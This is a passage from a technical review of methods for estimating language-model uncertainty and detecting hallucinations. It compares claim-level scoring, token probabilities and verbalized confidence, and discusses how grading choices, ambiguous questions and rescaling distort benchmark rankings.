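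How the model is asked for its confidence also matters. Jiang and colleagues found that confidence stated while the model was extracting the claims had an AUROC of only about 0.54 on biographies. Asking in a separate step after extraction raised it to between 0.68 and 0.75, still well below counting.

Simple entailment also needs less computation. With ten samples, it needs 11 extra generations per response, including one to extract the claims. The graph methods need about 31 because they also split every sample and merge the results. Question-based scoring with one question per claim needs about 176 for a response with 25 claims. Five samples would be enough for claim–response entailment, since further samples added less than 0.01 to AUROC.

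Few of the claim-level scores were well calibrated (ECE below 0.1). A threshold chosen on biographies worked almost as well on science and geography, and vice versa, but a threshold chosen for one method often failed for another.

### Removing doubtful claims

Claim scores let a system repair a response instead of rejecting it. The system drops every claim that scores below a confidence threshold, and a language model writes a new text from the remaining claims. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the least confident half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 0.72 to about 0.90.

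Of every 100 claims, about 72 are true before filtering. The filter keeps 50, of which about 45 are true, so it removes about 23 of the 28 false claims but also about 27 true ones. A lower threshold would keep more true claims and more false ones.

Jiang and colleagues recover some of the lost content by pooling claims from all the samples instead of using only one response. With closeness scores, their system produced 70% more true claims than the best baseline when 95% of its claims had to be correct. However, pooling lowered the highest accuracy they could reach, which is a drawback when accuracy matters most.

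Bouchard and colleagues warn that a filtered text sounds more confident because the doubtful parts have been removed, even though some errors remain. Their software therefore returns the original response and the score of every claim along with the filtered text.

### Token probabilities with faster splitting

Sampling and claim extraction can easily take longer than writing the answer. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for systems that must check text as the model writes it. It contains 4,873 answers in English, French, Spanish and German from four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the scores of the 24 most likely candidates for each token.

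A simple rule splits the text into claims by starting a new one at each punctuation mark or common function word. This takes 0.2% of the time needed to generate the answers, and every claim lines up with its tokens. When Fadeeva and colleagues used a language model to extract claims, they could not match about 5% of one model's claims to the original text. But the rule produces fragments instead of full statements. For example, it would split "The first Carolingian king was Clovis" before "was", so the claim to mark as false would be "was Clovis".

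| Score | AUROC | Added time, relative to generation |
|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.772 | 124% |
| SAR | 0.746 | 22% |
| Token entropy | 0.737 | 0.5% |
| Probability of the most likely token | 0.732 | 0.5% |
| Probability of the token written | 0.732 | 0.5% |

CCP was again the best, but by only 0.035 over an entropy score that takes almost no time to compute. Estimates of CCP's computational overhead disagree. Fadeeva and colleagues measured 3% to 8%, excluding claim extraction, but they used different hardware and a different implementation, so anyone planning to use CCP would need to measure the overhead on their own system.

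Even CCP caught only 48% of the false claims at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones. The real figure may be lower, because the benchmark keeps only answers for which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed on every claim. This filter removed 39% of the claims, including the most ambiguous. The answers are also short, averaging about 25 tokens, so *MUCH* tests the scoring of individual claims more than the scoring of long texts.

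### Long outputs with one correct answer

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids grading errors by using tasks with long outputs that a program can check exactly. Its benchmark, SALT, includes tasks such as multiplying two matrices, predicting what a piece of code returns, and writing the complementary strand of a DNA sequence. The paper tests more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

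Scores from token probabilities beat stated confidence on ranking and calibration, but these tasks suit token probabilities unusually well. A matrix entry of 135 has only one correct form, so the model cannot split its probability among several wordings of the same answer, as it can in a biography.

Ranking was better for whole lines, such as a matrix row, than for the smallest units, such as one entry. Bouchard and colleagues found the opposite, with claims easier to rank than sentences. This is probably because a sentence in a biography may combine a well-known fact with an invented one, so that one raises the sentence's score and the other lowers it. The entries of a matrix row come from the same kind of calculation, so combining their scores may average out some of the noise.

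SALT also separates two forms of AUROC. One pools the units from all outputs, so a score can rate well just by separating hard tasks from easy ones. The other compares units only within the same output, which is closer to what a reader needs when deciding which part of a text to check. For the smallest units, many models had within-output AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.70, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing.

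Mistakes also came in runs. When 15% of the earlier units in an output were wrong, only about half of the following ones were right. To test whether the early errors caused the later ones, Amit and colleagues edited the beginnings of DNA answers and had the models continue. Inserting errors lowered the accuracy of the next unit, and correcting errors raised it by a smaller amount. A score that treats each claim in isolation does not use this information.

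Reasoning before answering improved accuracy and calibration but reduced AUROC by 23%. The better calibration came entirely from the higher accuracy. AUROC may have fallen because SALT scores only the final answer. After a long chain of thought, the model may largely be copying a result it has already reached, and the tokens of a copied mistake can be as probable as those of a copied correct answer.

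### When asking the model did best

On generated text, then, stated confidence trailed the best alternative in all three of the studies that included it. Zhou and colleagues found it ahead when the task was to judge supplied claims. Their system asks a model for one argument supporting the claim and one attacking it, gives each argument a confidence score, and combines the scores with a fixed formula. If the claim starts at a neutral 0.5 and has one argument on each side, the result is:

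Final score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (confidence in the supporting argument − confidence in the attacking argument)

If the supporting argument scores 0.8 and the opposing argument scores 0.3, the claim's final score is 0.75. The system predicts that a claim is true if its final score is above 0.5, which in this setting means that the supporting argument has the higher confidence.

The study compared direct prompting, in which the model outputs a percentage for each argument, with semantic entropy, eccentricity and LUQ. It tested 36 configurations, which combined three datasets, three models, a starting value for the claim of either 0.5 or the model's own estimate, and one or two layers of arguments. Direct prompting had the highest accuracy in 25 configurations and was never significantly worse than the best method. LUQ was best in 10, including one tie.

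In half of the configurations, the claim's starting score came from asking the model, regardless of which method scored the arguments, and this hides part of the difference between the methods. Direct prompting was best or tied for best in 16 of the 18 configurations with a neutral starting score, compared with 9 of the 18 where the model gave the starting score. For example, with a neutral starting score and one layer of arguments, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on misconceptions from TruthfulQA was 74.8% with direct prompting and 61.0% with LUQ.

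The study tested only small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini) and ran each configuration once. LUQ did best in ten configurations, seven of them with Llama. Direct prompting did best in 11 of 12 configurations with GPT-4o mini, the most accurate of the three models, so the advantage of either method might not carry over to other models.

The sampling scores also needed rescaling, which the stated percentages did not. Rescaling may have made them less accurate, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. With a neutral start and one layer of arguments, only the order of the two scores matters, and rescaling should mostly preserve that order. Direct prompting still won four of those nine configurations by more than 0.09.

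Comparing whole texts is a more serious handicap. This study's version of LUQ did not split the arguments into sentences, the step Zhang and colleagues had added to make sampling work on longer text. The study also did not test claim–response entailment, the strongest simple method in Bouchard and colleagues' tests.

The task probably matters even more. A prompt that asks for an argument fixes the conclusion in advance. Asked to support the false claim "Chicago hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics", a model might point out every time that the organizers awarded the Games to Chicago. The samples would agree closely, so the argument would get high confidence. Arguments against the claim might vary more, since one could name St. Louis and another could explain why the Games moved. Agreement then reflects how many ways there are to argue for a conclusion, not whether it is true. A prompt for a biography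 leaves the facts open, so disagreement about a birthplace is much better evidence that the model is uncertain.

Direct prompting also gave the model more information. Its prompt showed the model the disputed claim and asked whether the argument was accurate and how well it supported or refuted the claim. A model that has learned that St. Louis hosted the Games could give the argument for Chicago a low score because its conclusion is false, even if every fact in it is correct. Some of the advantage may therefore come from judging the claim itself. To help determine how much, researchers could check the separate statements in each argument against other samples, and ask the model for its confidence in those statements without showing it the disputed claim.

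## Why the comparisons disagree

Two benchmarks can give different results for the same method on the same kind of question. The claim-level studies disagreed partly because they used different tasks, but the rankings of methods also differ between benchmarks on ordinary trivia questions. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers grade the answers and which questions they ask.

### When length affects both the score and the label

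AUROC compares the scores of correct and incorrect answers, so marking errors change the result. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when these errors matter most. They begin with errors that have nothing to do with the uncertainty score. Let a be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers marked incorrect that really are incorrect. Their formula then simplifies to:

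Measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.71, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 has a measured AUROC of 0.64. Both measured values are too low, but the better method still ranks first.

The ranking of methods can change when the same factor affects both the uncertainty score and the grading of answers. Answer length is the clearest case. Sequence probability falls with every added token, and so does ROUGE-L, because it depends on how much of the answer matches the reference. If the reference is "St. Louis", an answer of 12 or more words cannot reach the commonly used threshold of 0.3, even if it names the right city.

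Suppose a test contains two copies of each of these answers:

| Answer | Truly correct? | Mark from ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | Yes | Correct |
| The 1904 Summer Olympics took place in the city of St. Louis, in the state of Missouri | Yes | Incorrect (0.21) |
| Chicago | No | Incorrect |
| The 1904 Summer Olympics took place in the city of Chicago, in the state of Illinois | No | Incorrect |

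A confidence score based only on length, high for short answers and low for long ones, has a true AUROC of 0.5, because half the correct answers and half the incorrect ones are short. Under the ROUGE-L marks, two answers are "correct" and six are "incorrect", which makes 12 pairs. The "correct" answer has the higher score in eight pairs and ties in four, and each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (8 + 2) / 12 = 0.83. A score that is high for long answers and low for short ones would get 0.17.

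Santilli and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They tested eight uncertainty methods with four models of about 7 billion parameters on four question sets, and graded the answers in seven ways. The grading method changed how the uncertainty methods ranked, especially sequence probability, perplexity and hidden-state probes. Two baselines that only counted tokens or characters were competitive when word overlap or text embeddings determined which answers were correct, but came last when a language model judged them. Language-model judges agreed most closely with the people who checked 450 answers.

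A second study, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), shows how much the results for individual scores can change. The table gives their AUROC for Mistral-7B on the open version of Natural Questions. EigenScore, the score used by INSIDE, and eRank both measure how varied the network's hidden states are.

| Score | Marked by ROUGE-L | Marked by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
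| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Semantic entropy goes from fourth place to first. The paper reports perplexity's fall as 45.9%, but it divides the fall by the lower figure. The fall is 31% of the ROUGE-L result. The effect varies by model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the three-dataset averages for perplexity and semantic entropy change by no more than 0.01.

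Answer length can still be a useful signal. With example answers in the prompt and GPT-4o mini as the judge, Mistral's incorrect answers tended to be longer, and length had an average AUROC of 0.693, above perplexity (0.635) and not far below semantic entropy (0.732). Santilli and colleagues' prompt asked for one brief sentence, which may have left less room for length to vary and could explain why it did so badly in their tests. Removing every effect of length from a score could therefore discard useful information.

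### Better marking, and its limits

Both studies recommend a language-model judge. ROUGE-L recall, which measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer, also avoids the length problem, but it would give "Chicago, not St. Louis" a perfect score if the reference were "St. Louis". Putting example answers in the prompt also helps, because the model's answers then look more like the references. In *The Illusion of Progress*, this cut eRank's average loss for Llama from 16.7% to 4.2%.

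Language models used to judge answers make errors of their own. Santilli and colleagues warn that these errors may inflate an uncertainty method's result if the same model is also part of that method. They also suggest that judges might respond to vocabulary or writing style. This could favour verbalized confidence if a model writes differently when it states high confidence, but they did not test this.

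*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* measured how much a researcher could improve a method's ranking by picking a convenient marking rule. G-NLL was among the three best methods in 38% of the tests when marks were averaged over several judges, and in 69% under the most favourable rule. The same change raised perplexity from 13% to 44% and answer length from 31% to 56%.

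The paper proposes computing AUROC separately for several judge models and prompts, then averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of a method's result could reach 0.04, and using four judges roughly halved it. A lead of 0.01 or 0.02 on one dataset with one judge is therefore weak evidence that a method is better. The paper also recommends using tasks such as code and math where possible, because a program can check the answers exactly.

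Better marking cannot fix a dataset whose text reveals which answers are hallucinated. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that a simple text-similarity baseline, with no access to the model's internals, could detect hallucinations almost perfectly on some widely used datasets because of how their creators had built them. After controlling for this, it found that most of the 22 detection methods tested were close to chance across 12 open models. The consistent exceptions were SAPLMA and DRIFT, two classifiers trained on hidden states.

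DRIFT is their own method, and some of the other evidence does not fit "close to chance". In a separate test on PopQA, SAPLMA came first with an AUROC of 0.88, but plain sequence probability reached 0.84. The warning probably applies most to datasets where a detector can succeed without any information from the model.

### Questions with several valid answers

A trivia question normally has one correct answer, so a model that gives five different answers must be wrong at least some of the time. This is no longer true if the question has several. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, describe the difference with two probability distributions over possible answers. The model's distribution is p and the reference distribution is p*. They define:

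Total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

H(p*) is the entropy of the reference distribution, or aleatoric uncertainty. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the reference, and is the epistemic uncertainty in this decomposition. With one valid answer, H(p*) is 0 and the divergence is −log p(correct answer). A model that spreads its probability widely gives little to the correct answer, so high entropy guarantees a large divergence.

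Suppose a model gives Chicago and St. Louis a probability of 0.5 each. If the question is which city hosted the 1904 Games, only St. Louis is right, and the divergence is log 2, or 0.69. If the question asks for a city that the organizers chose at any point, both are right, and the divergence is 0 if the reference also gives each a probability of 0.5. The entropy of the model's answers is 0.69 in both cases, and any other formula that uses only p also gives the same value for both.

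To test this, Tomov and colleagues added reference probabilities to two existing question sets, creating MAQA* (468 questions) and AmbigQA* (2,553). They estimated the probabilities by counting how often each answer appears in English Wikipedia together with keywords from the question. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

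The next table gives averages over six models. The figures work like AUROC, but they measure how well each score ranks questions by divergence.

| Score | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Disagreement among three different models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

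On the most ambiguous questions, several uncertainty scores tended to be lower when the model's answers diverged more from the reference distribution. When a question has many valid answers, a model that always gives the same one has low entropy but is far from that distribution.

This target is different from correctness. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" 1% of the time has a divergence of 0.89, while one that matches Wikipedia's frequencies has a divergence of 0. Both give a valid answer every time, and someone who wants the name of one princess has no reason to trust the first model less. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that models approach these frequencies with more training data. The near-random results show that the scores do not measure distance from the reference distribution, but the scores may still catch wrong answers.

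### Testing each source of uncertainty separately

*Why Don't You Know?* tests the more practical question by accepting any valid answer. Its dataset has 539 groups of three related questions. GPT-5 rewrote these from an earlier dataset, and people then checked them. In each group, one question has a single answer, one has several valid answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacks information needed to answer it. The only correct response to the third is to ask for clarification.

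The study tested 16 methods on GPT-4.1 and four open models. The table gives the average prediction rejection ratio, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Semantic density combines token probabilities with similarity among samples.

| Score | One answer | Several valid answers | One answer, plus unclear questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
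| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 | 0.372 |
| Entropy over sampled strings | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Every method got worse, but by different amounts. Verbalized confidence fell from second place on single-answer questions to last on questions with several valid answers, and semantic density fell from first to eleventh. Semantic entropy was best on questions with several answers, but its advantage over string entropy was tiny and disappeared when the test combined all three types.

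The two kinds of difficulty bias the scores in opposite directions. A question with several valid answers makes the model look too uncertain, because its samples differ even when they are all right, while an unclear question can make it look too confident, because it picks one interpretation and sticks to it. The models almost never asked for clarification, and their uncertainty scores were lower on unclear questions than on ordinary questions they got wrong.

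Verbalized confidence performs very differently across models, and its average obscures this. On single-answer questions, its rejection ratio was 0.855 for GPT-4.1 but only 0.427 for Llama 3.1 8B. On questions with several valid answers, it stayed competitive for GPT-4.1, but its performance dropped sharply for Llama 3.3 70B. Yet it was the best method for Llama 3.3 70B on the test with unclear questions. Verbalized confidence could therefore rank near the top or the bottom of a benchmark, depending on the benchmark's models and questions.

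Even two datasets described as ambiguous can give different results. *MAQA* (2024) found that AUROC fell much more on its own multi-answer questions than on the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA. Its explanation is that most questions in AmbigQA still call for one answer.

The simplest correction is to report results separately for each kind of question. For unclear questions, clarification methods can separate uncertainty due to differing interpretations from uncertainty due to missing knowledge, and *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) also uses interpretations to measure ambiguity. Clarification doesn't help when a question is already clear but has many valid answers. For that case, Tomov and colleagues suggest training models to represent their uncertainty, since a formula applied to the finished model's answers cannot recover the missing information.

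### Scores that ignore the answer

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, checked whether confidence stays the same when it should and changes when it should. They tested ten methods on 11 models and four sets of factual questions, with three measures:

- Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence scores when the instruction changes but the answer's meaning does not. The ten instructions included "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question".
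- Stability is the same calculation for differently worded samples of one answer to a fixed prompt.
- Sensitivity is how much more confidence differs between the most common answer and the rarest one than among samples of the most common answer.

If the model gives every "St. Louis" sample a confidence of 0.90 and a "Chicago" sample 0.60, sensitivity is 0.30. The table gives averages over the 11 models on PopQA.

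| Score | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Sequence probability, rescaled | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| SAPLMA | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| P(IK) | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Changing the instruction moved most scores only slightly, with verbalized confidence moving by about 0.02 and P(True) by about 0.07. This stability is weak evidence in favor of verbalized confidence, because a model that always states 90% would be perfectly robust by the same measure. Verbalized confidence also hardly changed when the answer changed.

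The robustness result doesn't necessarily contradict Yang, Tsai and Yamada's finding that stated confidence depends strongly on the prompt. They varied how they asked for the confidence, whereas Xia and colleagues varied how they asked for the answer. Xia and colleagues also compared only prompts that produced equivalent answers, which excludes cases where the new wording changed the answer.

P(IK) has no sensitivity because it is computed from the question alone. It gives St. Louis and Chicago the same confidence, yet its AUROC is 0.82. Xia and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simulation in which the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. A score equal to this chance, regardless of the answer given, gets an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01. If every question were equally hard, the same score would have an AUROC of 0.5.

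The mix of easy and hard questions can therefore change a method's result even when the method stays the same. A wide range of difficulty favours scores that distinguish hard questions from easy ones, including P(IK). Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv found the same problem in long outputs and avoided it by comparing units within one output.

Measuring sensitivity alongside AUROC would show which scores depend on the answer. This matters most when a system has to choose between candidate answers to the same question. P(True), sequence probability and SAPLMA are more sensitive than verbalized confidence or P(IK). The sensitivity test leaves out output-variation methods because its measures require several answers. Those methods would not necessarily do well, because two different answers that appear equally often in the samples could get the same score.

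### Rescaling and tuning

Sequence probability appears twice in the last table because Xia and colleagues also adjusted it with Platt scaling, which uses labelled answers to learn how to rescale and shift the scores. This left AUROC unchanged on PopQA and SciQ. ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.28 on PopQA but rose from 0.08 to 0.10 on SciQ. Platt scaling also narrowed the range of the scores, which raised robustness and lowered sensitivity even though the order of the answers stayed the same. Differences in robustness between two methods may therefore partly reflect the scales of their scores.

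Simple rescaling between the lowest and highest scores is also sensitive to outliers. Suppose an answer has a log-probability of −0.4 and the highest possible value is 0. If the lowest value in the test is −4, the answer's rescaled confidence is 0.90. One unusually long answer with a log-probability of −40 would raise that confidence to 0.99 and could make the method look badly overconfident.

On SciQ, a score based on the model's attention patterns had the lowest ECE of the ten methods (0.02) but also the lowest AUROC (0.55).

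Rescaling a method's scores with labelled answers gives it an advantage over methods that aren't rescaled. If an evaluator rescales token probabilities but not stated confidence, the rescaled scores gain information about the model's accuracy that the stated confidence lacks. A fairer comparison would fit the same kind of rescaling to every method and report ECE before and after where possible.

The size of the tuning set also matters. Wang and Zhang tuned on 50 questions per dataset, while Xia and colleagues had 2,000 training questions for each. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 7 percentage points on 50 questions and about 1 point on 2,000. Small differences in ECE between methods tuned on 50 questions could easily come from the choice of questions.

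### Samples, NLI models and versions of a method

Output-variation methods also depend on choices, such as the number of sampled answers, that many benchmarks fix without testing alternatives. Too few samples put these methods at a disadvantage, as Cox and colleagues showed in tests with 6 and 12 answers to one wording of a question. Benchmarks that use 5, 10 or 20 samples therefore give the same method different amounts of information. Plotting AUROC against the number of generated answers would make the comparison clearer, especially with methods that need only one answer.

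The model that groups the answers can also affect the results. Santilli and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small NLI model, to compute semantic entropy, while Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5. A weaker model may more often separate answers that mean the same thing, which inflates the entropy. The two studies also differ in their models and data, so comparing them cannot reveal how much the grouping model contributed. Regrouping the same saved answers with a second NLI model would isolate the effect of the grouping model.

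The rank of semantic entropy also depends on the formula used to compute it. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, it was among the top three methods in 56% of the tests when it used length-normalized probabilities, but in only 13% when it used raw ones. The same judges marked both versions, so better labels cannot remove this difference, and benchmark reports need to specify which formula was used.

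The same paper proposes combining results from many settings into an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. This reduces the influence of any one dataset or marking rule, but the rating still depends on which settings the evaluator includes. A single number would also hide a reversal like the one for verbalized confidence on questions with several valid answers.
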